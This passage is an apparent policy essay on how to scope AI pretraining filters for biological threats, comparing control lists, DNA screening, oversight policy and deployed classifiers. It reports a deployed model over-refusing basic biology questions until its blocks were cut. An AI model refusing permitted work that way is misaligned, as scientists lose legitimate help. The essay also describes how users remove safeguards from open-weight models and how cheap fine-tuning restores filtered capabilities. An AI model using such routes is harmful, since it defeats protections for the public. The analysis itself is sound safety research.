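None of these rules requires a pretraining filter. California and New York leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. The Code lists "filtering and cleaning training data" as one example of a safety measure, alongside refusals, monitoring and restricted access. The two state laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than was used to train the small open-weight models on which researchers have tested filters.

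The legal definitions give the broader view limited support, because a large developer that considered only pandemics would be ignoring harms that the laws treat as catastrophic. But it could meet its obligations on those harms by training the model to refuse, without filtering the training data.

### Should the worst outcomes come first?

Defenders of a narrow filter can accept all of this and still reply that experts' time is limited, so developers should spend it on the attacks that could kill the most people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provides some figures for that argument. Righetti, working at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, estimated the danger from lone attackers or very small groups trying to start an epidemic if a future AI system gave many more science graduates the necessary laboratory skills and helped them plan, with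 no new safeguards in place.

In his central estimate, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The 14,000 figure is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000.

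An attack can meet the legal threshold for a catastrophe and still be a small part of the total risk. AI would have to cause about 240 additional attacks a year, each killing 50 people, to match the 12,000 extra deaths expected each year, or 120 such attacks on the reviewers' lower figures. Righetti values the added deaths at roughly $100 billion a year, which equals the damage from a hundred attacks on farming that each cost $1 billion.

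However, Righetti calls his scenario one narrow pathway and says that others, such as anthrax and misuse by states, need separate analysis. His figures set a high bar for other threats but don't show how close any of them come to it. Some attacks would also do far more damage than the legal minimum, so fewer of them would be needed to reach that bar.

It is sensible for experts to start with the threats that could do the most harm, but less clearly right for them to keep working only on those. Once a developer has removed most of the text on pandemic viruses, further work on that subject will remove less and less, and the same effort may improve safety more on a new subject. A narrow filter may also lead attackers to ask about agents it doesn't cover. Small terrorist cells could do this, since Ackerman and colleagues suggest that they gain most from a model that helps them get any working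 agent at all. Even then, the filter would have achieved something if it pushed an attacker from a weapon that could kill millions to one that could kill hundreds.

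## The case for following official control lists

A developer who wants to filter every severe biological threat must first decide which threats are severe. Few AI companies employ people who can judge how dangerous a cattle disease, a shellfish poison and a potato fungus are. Governments already make these judgements when they list dangerous pathogens and toxins to regulate laboratories and exports. The developer could use those lists to set the filter's scope.

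Official control lists cover toxins, livestock diseases and crop diseases, which the best-documented filter covers only by chance. Officials revise the lists using advice from scientists and government modelling that a company could not easily repeat, so following the lists partly makes up for the intelligence that Hersman and Nelson say companies lack.

Official control lists are also public, so a company that adopts one reveals nothing new, and outsiders can check what its filter is meant to cover. They couldn't do this if the company wrote its own catalogue of dangerous subjects, because that document would be sensitive and the company would have to keep it secret.

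People tend to assume that filters should follow official control lists more than they argue for it. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) searched biology papers for risky research using terms taken from United States policy and an international export list. A filter designer who needs a defensible boundary quickly may well do the same.

### The United States select agent list

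The US list, the Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025), has 63 entries. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulates its share through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Department of Agriculture regulates its share through the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). HHS alone regulates 36 entries that threaten people, including all nine toxins. Both departments regulate eight "overlap" entries that threaten people and animals. Agriculture alone regulates 13 livestock pathogens and six plant pathogens.

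The law gives each department its own listing criteria. HHS must consider an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines work against it, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the final rule behind the current HHS entries. The Department of Agriculture must also consider the effect on the production and marketability of animal and plant products, according to APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024). Because contagiousness is one consideration among several and economic loss is a ground for listing, the list is much closer to the broad view of filtering than to the pandemic view.

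Fifteen entries are marked Tier 1, which subjects them to stricter security rules. An executive order reserves this mark for agents that present the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Tier 1 includes two livestock viruses, foot-and-mouth disease virus and rinderpest virus, but no plant pathogens.

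Tier 1 status depends on more than danger, which makes it an imperfect way to shorten the list of 63 entries. In 2024 HHS proposed to remove the status from the bacteria that produce botulinum neurotoxin and keep it on the toxin. HHS ended up keeping it on both, although the Federal Register notice records that it still thought the bacteria fell short of the Tier 1 standard. It did so because laboratories that handle both, and their inspectors, would have had trouble working out which rules applied to which material. That is a sensible reason for a regulator, but it has no bearing on which documents a developer should filter from training data.

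The rules on toxins also depend on quantity. Amounts up to a set limit, which HHS calls an exclusion amount, fall outside the regulations. In January 2025, HHS raised the limit for short, paralytic alpha conotoxins from 100 to 200 milligrams, after government models of possible attacks suggested that the old limit was out of line with those for comparable toxins. Quantity limits make sense for stored toxins, because a small sample is less dangerous than a large one, but they have no equivalent for text, because the danger of a toxicology paper doesn't depend on how much toxin the laboratory had.

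### The Australia Group's lists

The Australia Group is an informal body of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Its lists are public, and many countries outside the group use them too, according to the chair's statement from the June meeting of the Australia Group (2026). A company that sells models in many countries might therefore prefer them to one government's list.

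The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), dated March 27, has 103 entries, after the group removed one virus that month. It also has a warning list of seven organisms, one of which the group describes as ubiquitous but "worthy of special caution" because past weapons programmes acquired it. The group's separate *List of Plant Pathogens for Export Control* (2022) has 18 entries and four more that the group recommends for awareness-raising.

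| Type | US: HHS | US: overlap | US: livestock | US: plant | US total | Australia Group: human and animal | Australia Group: plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 21 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 36 | 57 | 2 |
| Bacteria | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 22 | 5 |
| Fungi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Toxins | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 0 |
| All entries | 36 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 63 | 103 | 18 |
| Entries with Tier 1 mark | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 15 | None | None |

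The table leaves out the warning and awareness items. Like the Australia Group, it counts some fungus-like organisms as fungi and a viroid (an infectious strand of RNA simpler than a virus) as a virus. The totals are only a rough guide to breadth, because a single entry can cover one strain or a whole genus.

The Australia Group names more than twice as many toxins as the United States and three times as many plant pathogens, but the lists differ in more than length. Two of the six US plant entries, *Coniothyrium glycines* and *Rathayibacter toxicus*, are absent from the Australia Group's plant list. The Australia Group puts one US Tier 1 bacterium only on its warning list. It also lists four hantaviruses that HHS considered adding to the US list in 2024 but left off, partly because they spread so little between people.

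The two lists serve different purposes, so these differences don't mean that either body made a mistake. The US list regulates domestic laboratories, so officials weigh each entry against the burden on American researchers. The Australia Group wants to stop exports from contributing to weapons programmes, and its members' stated concerns are largely about governments. Neither purpose matches that of a pretraining filter, which would hinder governments less than any other attackers.

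The United States alone has more than one official list. The Commerce Department has long written the Australia Group's decisions into American export rules. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions* (2015) changed the US export list after the group merged its human and animal lists. An American laboratory may therefore need a licence to ship a pathogen abroad even if the select agent rules no longer cover it.

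### Why the United States removed five agents

On January 16, 2025, the United States removed five agents from its select agent list, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. They were the bacteria *Brucella abortus*, *Brucella melitensis* and *Brucella suis*, African horse sickness virus, and the plant pathogen *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*. All five remain on the Australia Group's lists, the plant pathogen on its plant list and the other four on its human and animal list.

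The *Brucella* species infect cattle, pigs, goats and wildlife, and people can catch brucellosis from animals. HHS gave three reasons for removing them: few patients die, people rarely infect one another, and antibiotics work. All 37 comments it received on the matter favoured removal. APHIS added that an effective vaccine exists for *B. abortus* and that quarantine and modern cattle farming limit its spread.

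Much of the support came from people who wanted to fight the disease. Livestock associations and state veterinarians told HHS that existing tests sometimes give false positives, which are expensive for ranchers, and that the rules slowed the development of better tests. Commenters also told both departments that the rules held back research on wildlife vaccines and ways to deliver them. HHS recorded the complaint that fewer scientists were entering the field. APHIS (2024) agreed that the rules burdened researchers, saying in its announcement that the regulations keep the public safe but "limit the amount and types of research" into countermeasures and treatments.

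African horse sickness was more contentious. One commenter pointed out that the disease kills a large share of infected horses, that insects able to carry it live in the United States, and that no vaccine is available there. APHIS accepted that the disease is deadly but replied that the law also requires it to consider how likely an agent is to be used as a weapon and what the effects would be. The virus doesn't pass directly from horse to horse, and vaccines exist abroad. The only comment on the plant pathogen supported removing it.

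The Department of Agriculture uses a test for listing agents that a filter's designer could borrow. Since the 2018 Farm Bill, the department has had to consider whether listing an agent would substantially harm research on solutions to the disease, and whether that harm would "substantially outweigh the risk" of leaving the agent off. The statute doesn't explicitly require HHS to apply this test, although HHS can consider any other criteria it thinks appropriate. A developer deciding whether to remove text about an agent faces much the same question.

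However, the right decision for a control list could easily be the wrong one for a filter. Select agent rules burden researchers with registration, inspections and background checks. A filter imposes none of these on a *Brucella* laboratory, but it may leave the laboratory with a model that knows little about *Brucella*. The US government can delist an agent because the paperwork outweighs the benefit, without any change in how hazardous the literature on it is. Delisting alone therefore doesn't show that a developer should drop the subject from a filter.

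The episode also shows how slowly lists change. The law requires a review at least every two years, but this one opened for public comment in March 2020, and an advisory committee needed seven meetings to review the first round of comments. The changes took effect nearly five years after the comment period opened, and AI developers released several generations of models in that time.

The US list does not appear to have changed since. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) describes a September 2026 proposal to introduce a form for reporting unregistered agents that are found unexpectedly, but the form would not add any agent to the list or remove one. HHS has said that it will reconsider monkeypox virus in its next review and may divide the list into more tiers.

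### Lists control materials, and filters remove text

Control lists were meant to govern biological materials, not what people read. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) regulates the possession, use and transfer of agents. The Australia Group's pathogen lists apply to isolated live cultures, isolated or extracted toxins, material deliberately contaminated with an agent, and certain genetic material and modified organisms. These definitions do not make an infected cow or a publication about cattle disease a controlled export.

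Export law covers some knowledge. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) includes both controlled equipment and know-how connected with it. At their 2026 meeting, members also discussed the benefits and risks of AI and "intangible technology transfer", meaning the export of knowledge by email, conversation or download.

But export rules generally exempt information that is already public. The US Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most published information or to fundamental research intended for publication, and the Australia Group makes a similar exception for information in the public domain. A government that requires a licence to export a vial of a listed bacterium will usually let anyone publish a journal article about it. Most pretraining data is published text, so these exemptions would generally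 cover it.

This weakens one argument for lists, that a developer who follows them is merely applying a line governments have drawn. Governments have restricted materials but mostly left published text alone, because scientists and doctors need it. A developer could still decide, as many people in the field think, that a model trained on thousands of papers is more dangerous than the papers themselves, but it would be making its own judgement rather than applying one from a control list.

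### What happens when a filter searches for the names

If a developer removed every document that contains a listed name, the filter would remove any paper on making the foot-and-mouth virus resist a vaccine, but also a leaflet that tells farmers what the disease looks like and which vet to call. The name is probably more common in harmless documents, since far more people need to recognize the disease than to study it in a secure laboratory.

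A filter based on a longer control list removes more material that people need for ordinary work. The Australia Group's list includes the bacteria that cause cholera and typhoid, the strains of *E. coli* behind many food recalls, and aflatoxins, which moulds produce in stored grain and nuts. A nurse in a cholera outbreak and a grain inspector both have ordinary reasons to want a model trained on material about these agents.

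A name-based filter would also remove more than the lists cover. The Australia Group exempts vaccines, along with licensed medicines that contain botulinum neurotoxin or conotoxins. The US list exempts weakened strains and inactive forms of toxins that officials have approved for exclusion. Monkeypox virus has two main branches, or clades, and only clade I is regulated. HHS considered narrowing the entry to that clade but kept the general name because the common diagnostic tests could not tell the two apart. A search for "monkeypox virus" would catch both clades and most news coverage of the 2022 outbreak.

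One US entry cannot be turned into a search term. It covers viruses that result from deliberately adding certain genetic material from the original SARS virus to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. SARS-CoV-2 itself has no entry, and a filter that searched for its name would remove a great deal of the literature on the COVID-19 pandemic to reach a handful of experiments.

Filtering by name can also miss documents that the developer wants to remove. Taxonomists rename organisms, and older papers keep the old names. The Australia Group prints former names in brackets beside many entries, and HHS now refers laboratories to a website for current virus names. A developer can collect synonyms, but it is much harder to catch a paper that describes a technique without naming the pathogen, or an informal article that uses only a nickname for the disease.

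Sharma and colleagues provide rough numbers for both kinds of error. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers for agent names, technical terms and policy terms drawn from the 2024 US research policy and the Australia Group's lists. The papers were posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, where biologists share work before peer review, and 2,361 of them, or 4.5 percent, matched. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then scored the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on each of 17 signs of risk. The team flagged any paper whose average score across three runs was 3 or more on at least one sign.

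GPT-4.1's scores flagged 232 of the 1,000 matching papers, so more than three-quarters did not raise concern, even though one high score out of 17 was enough to flag a paper. If the rest of the matches were similar, a filter that removed every match would remove 4.5 percent of all the papers to catch the roughly 1 percent that raised concern. The proportion of harmless matches is probably higher among ordinary web pages than among research papers, because listed names also turn up in travel advice and school homework.

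The number of worrying papers the search missed is harder to estimate. As a check, the team scored 500 papers that had not matched, and they averaged only 0.02. That is reassuring, but a sample of 500 can't rule out a low rate of worrying papers. Even if none of the 500 was worrying, the true rate among unmatched papers could plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent, or about 300 papers, compared with about 550 among the matches at the rate the team found. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that string matching "inevitably misses" relevant papers that use different words.

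These figures depend heavily on which model scores the papers. A second model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, gave the matching papers an average score of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16. The team had no large-scale check by human experts to determine which model was more accurate, and neither model read past the abstract. These doubts do not change the general pattern that most papers containing a listed name are not about anything alarming.

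Official lists can still help in a filter. Anthropic has tried matching agent names as one of several filtering methods. Official names could also go into a blocklist like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, which only selected documents to pass to a classifier. But that blocklist had thousands of terms, and the US and Australia Group lists have just 184 entries between them, many of them duplicates, so many other terms would be needed.

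### Agents that appear on no list

A classifier can clear the farm leaflet after the blocklist flags it, but if the blocklist contains only official names, documents about unlisted agents never reach the classifier. Unlisted agents include new ones, animal viruses that have never infected a person, and organisms that officials considered and left out. The crop fungus in a well-known 2025 US smuggling case is on neither the US list nor the Australia Group's.

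During HHS's review, one commenter wrote that a list no longer suits unknown, engineered and accidental hazards, and asked for a "tiered, risk-based program" instead. HHS replied that it already considers transmissibility and that the law requires it to keep a list. Another commenter wanted oversight of genetic material that could be used to create select agents. HHS made no change but acknowledged that technology is making it easier to create dangerous agents synthetically.

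Legal clarity is a fair reason for HHS to use a list, because laboratories need to know whether they are breaking the rules. A criminal penalty for possessing "something dangerous" would be intolerably vague. AI developers have more freedom, because no statute requires them to use a list and wrongly removing a document from a training set punishes nobody. They could define scope by what a document would help someone do, as American policy has begun to do in two neighbouring fields.

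### DNA orders: a list with functions added

Under US guidance from 2010, companies that make DNA to order checked customers' orders for sequences unique to regulated agents, meaning those on the select agent list or the Commerce Department's export list. The guidance later expanded to include all sequences that contribute to "pathogenicity or toxicity, whether from regulated or unregulated agents", according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness. The 2023 text in the Federal Register reaffirms the check against regulated agents and says that screening should evolve to cover the other sequences.

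A 2024 framework made federal research funding conditional on using suppliers that screen orders. Until October 13, 2026, suppliers were to look for the closest matches to listed agents, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. After that date, the screening was due to widen to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from unlisted agents. In May 2025, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the whole framework.

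The White House released the replacement, a national screening policy, on November 5, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA-making machines from approved suppliers, which have to verify customers and screen orders. The government is phasing in the rules over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article. The policy does not bind researchers without federal money, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* asks Congress to close that gap.

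The 2023 US guidance treats the list as a minimum and widens coverage with criteria based on function. The Australia Group also uses function, but more cautiously, to narrow what its list covers. Its controls on genetic material cover any gene specific to a listed virus, but for listed bacteria and fungi they cover only genes that are a significant hazard in themselves or could "endow or enhance pathogenicity". The group defines that phrase by effects such as changes in transmissibility or in resistance to treatment.

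A developer worried about losing useful science would have the filter remove a document only if it both mentions a listed agent and describes hazardous work. That would keep the farm leaflet in the training data, but also every paper on an unlisted agent. A developer more worried about omissions would remove documents about hazardous work on any agent, and would use the list only to make sure the filter catches the best-known agents.

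### Research oversight: from a list to outcomes

American rules on risky research have moved further from lists. The U.S. government's (2012) policy on dual-use research, meaning legitimate work that others could misuse, covered "certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins", and a 2024 policy covered more agents. Texas Tech University's *Research Subject to Category 1 Oversight*, a guide for the university's researchers, says the government expanded coverage in recognition that other agents, if manipulated in certain ways, could harm agriculture, food security and the economy as well as public health.

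In July 2026 the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced both. It announces a shift from "the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach" and contains no list of agents. The government will not fund research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, defeating vaccines or treatments, or recreating an extinct agent.

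The definitions cover every group whose place in a filter is disputed. "Biological agents" include toxins and anything that can cause disease in people, animals or plants. Serious harm includes trade losses for an important agricultural commodity, and it is unclear whether California's and New York's AI laws cover such losses. Resistance to "agriculturally useful" treatments counts, as does resistance to medicines. The policy therefore covers more kinds of threat than the WMDP threat model does, even though it names no pathogen.

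An official list is easier to apply than a broad category because anyone can check whether *Yersinia pestis* is on the select agent list without waiting for guidance. Some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording of the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research will confuse researchers about which studies the government will support, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down research in them would impede the response to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects already identified as potentially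 dangerous on hold until the agency had worked out its own requirements.

The policy relies on people to interpret its vague definitions. Scientists must assess their own proposals and attest to the result in writing. Each institution that does potentially dangerous work needs a review panel of at least five qualified members, and a national board then has about 90 days to consider any proposal that might count as dangerous. Committees can't review every document in a training set of hundreds of millions. A developer who adopted the seven outcomes would have to rely on a classifier to apply definitions that experts in the field say they find unclear.

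The policy also applies to laboratory work and largely leaves the literature alone. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless an institution or country of concern is involved, and the official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing basic or applied work. It keeps the select agent and export rules in force. The government therefore still uses lists to decide who may own or ship a pathogen, where a yes-or-no answer is essential, even though it says it has moved on from them.

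The usefulness of a filter depends largely on whether a model can apply outcomes like these consistently. Sharma and colleagues used 17 signs, several of which resemble the seven outcomes, and measured how well GPT-4.1's repeated scores agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.80 on whether a paper described making an agent more harmful and 0.75 on transmissibility, but only 0.33 on whether a paper revealed routes of synthesis. Newer models would probably score more consistently, but their scores could still be wrong, so a developer would need experts to label enough examples to check them.

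## The case for leaving these agents to safeguards after training

A developer who doubts that a classifier can sort training documents reliably may prefer to leave them all in and control what the finished model does. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, argued for this in a 2026 post on X. Wei agrees that the main advantage of filtering is that jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less if a model lacks the knowledge. But Anthropic considered filtering out knowledge of chemical and biological weapons and decided it was a poor fit.

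According to Wei, removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do, and broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have helped, but Wei expects an effective filter would have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would make models much less useful to scientists, and Wei isn't convinced the reduction in risk would be worth it.

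Wei's post does not discuss crops or livestock, but its argument easily extends to them. If a model's ability to help with a weapon comes mostly from ordinary science, removing the few documents about attacks on farming would achieve little. A filter broad enough to make a difference would also remove much of plant pathology and veterinary medicine.

### Safeguards that a developer can revise

Wei prefers what Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Unlike the classifiers in a pretraining filter, these monitor a deployed model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version was similarly robust in synthetic tests and raised refusal rates by only 0.38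 percent.

Wei values these classifiers partly because Anthropic can adapt them to different threats and update them when new jailbreaks appear. This flexibility is especially useful for toxins and agricultural agents, because nobody has settled whether they belong in the scope. A developer could start by blocking help with pandemic viruses and add a livestock disease if tests showed that models gave attackers real help with it. Without waiting for the next model, it could also drop a subject, as the US government dropped *Brucella* from its list.

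Mistakes are also easier to notice when safeguards are added after training. A vet whose question about cattle disease is blocked can complain, and the developer can look at the exchange. If a pretraining filter has removed the subject, the vet gets a vague or wrong answer, and both the vet and the developer may not realise that the filter caused it.

Anthropic has already had to make a large correction of this kind. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and a day later The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) covered the model's refusals. By August 7 the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, so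 the deployed model's safeguards covered more than viruses.

Wei's worry about lost science applies to classifiers as well as to overbroad training-data filters, because classifiers on a deployed model can also block ordinary biology. But Anthropic fixed much of the problem in two months on a model it had already released. A company that had filtered the same material out of the training data would have had to train the model further to put it back.

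These safeguards also work only where they are switched on. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A pretraining filter can't be left off by accident in one part of a business. Classifiers may also fail when they are on. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

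### Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment

Anthropic had earlier published a more hopeful account of filtering. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues reported trying six ways to score how harmful a document is.

| Method | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, judges the text |
| Prompted classifier | A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judges the text against written rules |
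| Fine-tuned comparison | A model trained on harmful text predicts the document's words; the document is suspect if this model does much better than an ordinary one |
| Prompted comparison | The same, except that the model sees harmful examples in its prompt instead of training on them |
| FastText | A simple, cheap program looks for telltale words and pairs of words |
| Named-entity matching | A program measures how densely the text mentions names from a list |

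The team had no labelled documents for comparing the methods, so it had Claude write some. The harmless documents were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The harmful ones were answers to questions from the WMDP benchmark, written by a version of Claude without the usual refusals. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole training set, so the team used the small fine-tuned model for that.

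It then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents, and tested both on multiple-choice questions drawn from WMDP. At the threshold the team chose, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent. Scores on general knowledge, ordinary science, prose, code and mathematics did not fall significantly.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 percent reduction, although accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The difference comes from guessing, which alone would score about 25 percent. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level and the filtered one 5.8 points above it:

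(8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33 percent

If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random, a score of 33.7 percent means it knows about 11.6 percent of the answers, and a score of 30.8 percent means it knows about 7.7 percent. By this estimate, the filter removed a third of what the model knew, which was very little to begin with. The estimate is rough because each score has a margin of 0.4 points, and shifting both scores by that much in opposite directions gives a reduction of anywhere from 25 to 41 percent.

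This may explain part of the apparent conflict with Wei. A company could fairly call the same result a one-third reduction or a small effect. Later tests on stronger models may also have gone worse, since Wei does not give figures or say which experiments the post refers to.

Adding the list of named agents to the fine-tuned classifier, so that either could flag a document, did not consistently improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier was already catching most of the harmful text that contained those names. This result gives little reason to expect that adding official control lists will improve a good classifier. However, the experiment could not have detected much benefit for subjects that WMDP barely covers. A list of crop diseases might still help a classifier trained without any examples of them.

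The team also used the prompted classifier to recheck documents that the fine-tuned one had flagged. This slightly raised the model's score on the harmful questions, even though the prompted classifier had done best on the documents Claude wrote. Chen and colleagues think real training documents may differ too much from Claude's, and that harm may be easier to teach through labelled examples than to define in a prompt. If so, a developer who wants to extend a filter to toxins or livestock disease will need labelled examples of each, because adding a sentence to the prompt won't be enough.

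### What O'Brien wants to know

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied to Wei in a personal capacity. O'Brien found it useful to hear from someone inside a leading company but thought that researchers needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction. Wei's post left out most of what they would need to judge Anthropic's results:

- how far dangerous abilities fell compared with knowledge of neighbouring, legitimate subjects
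- whether the filter was a simple blocklist or had several stages
- whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or trained the model further on safe material to repair the damage
- whether the tests resembled textbook questions or were practical tasks designed by experts
- whether Anthropic ran all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones

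The question about replacement matters most for estimating the harm to science. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the text they removed with extra general biology, which O'Brien says prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. The filtered model scored close to chance on WMDP's biology questions without a notable drop on a standard biology test. If Anthropic left this step out, Wei's estimate of that harm may be too high. Replacing papers on a dangerous livestock virus with general veterinary text might work similarly for agriculture, but it would not restore specialist knowledge of that virus.

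O'Brien's model had only 7 billion parameters, and a larger one might infer more of the removed information from the data that remained. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. It cites research in which models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of training data. However, Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual words and word fragments became more effective as models grew. O'Brien says that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research want to study how filtering scales but have lacked the computing power.

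O'Brien also replies that not every developer can rely on the safeguards Wei prefers. Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers, so it can put classifiers between the model and the user. Users of an open-weight model can often remove such classifiers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

Wei's conclusion may therefore be right for Claude but wrong for an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model gains little from being able to revise a safeguard that users can delete, so leaving toxins out of the filter comes close to having no protection against their misuse.

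### A second model for registered scientists

O'Brien also questions whether one model has to serve everyone. Detailed knowledge of dangerous biology may benefit a fairly small group of scientists, while the risk comes from the general public. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. More than 99 percent of users would get the general version, which might know biology up to the level of a first-year doctoral student. The developer would train the other version further on the removed text and offer it only to users who registered in advance, such as biologists.

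The two versions would share most of their training, so this would cost much less than pretraining two models from scratch. It would also make part of the filter's scope reversible, because a developer that removed too much about crop disease could teach the model the subject later. Adding a subject is easier than getting a model to forget one, so a developer unsure about a subject has a reason to filter more at first.

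The same reversibility helps an attacker who has an open-weight model and can find the missing papers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* found that about $80 of processor time restored the performance that protein models had lost to filtering, even at the largest size tested. Language models may be harder to restore, but the result is a reason not to treat a filter as permanent.

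Companies already offer restricted models, though they don't divide the knowledge as O'Brien proposes. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through trusted-access programmes. Using one model for both spares Anthropic a second round of training, but anyone who stole Fable's weights would have all the knowledge in Mythos.

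OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a separate model for biology, which the company opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. At launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure settings.

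Conditions like these suit a university or a drug company better than a farm. People who need to know about livestock and crop diseases include country vets, feed inspectors and growers, many of whom work alone or in small businesses without a compliance department. Restricting agricultural disease information to registered users would affect far more people than doing the same for virology, a fairly small profession, unless the restricted part was very narrow.

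Registration also relies on scientists being safer users than other people. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Such cases may be rare, but checking credentials alone won't exclude these users, so the fuller model would need monitoring too.

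### Looking up what the model was never taught

Wei also worries that AI systems increasingly look up material instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic tried filtering that material too, but Wei says this did not give enough assurance against misuse.

Even if a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else, a developer whose model could search the web would still have to monitor what it found and what it did with the results. If that monitoring were good enough to stop misuse, the filter would add little. This argument is strong for a company that controls its model, although a filter might still help when the monitoring fails. It is weaker for open-weight models, which nobody monitors.

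Lookup also matters more when the missing information is easy to find and understand. A model can quickly find a published paper, but it may use the paper badly if it never learned the background. A narrow filter leaves that background in the training data, so the model needs to look up only a few missing facts. A broad filter makes lookup less useful, but only by removing the ordinary science that Wei wants to keep. Much of the literature on the disputed groups of agents is open because vets, doctors and growers rely on it, and a filter would not make it harder to find.

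### Whether knowledge is what stops a novice

All of these safeguards rest on the assumption that a model's knowledge would help an attacker. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) doubted that the models of the time helped much. They argued that getting information is only an early step towards an attack, and that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. In the studies they reviewed that compared AI with ordinary internet access, AI had not shown a statistically significant benefit.

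The largest test in a real laboratory came later. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that represented parts of a virology workflow. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring how much a model's knowledge helps when nothing blocks it.

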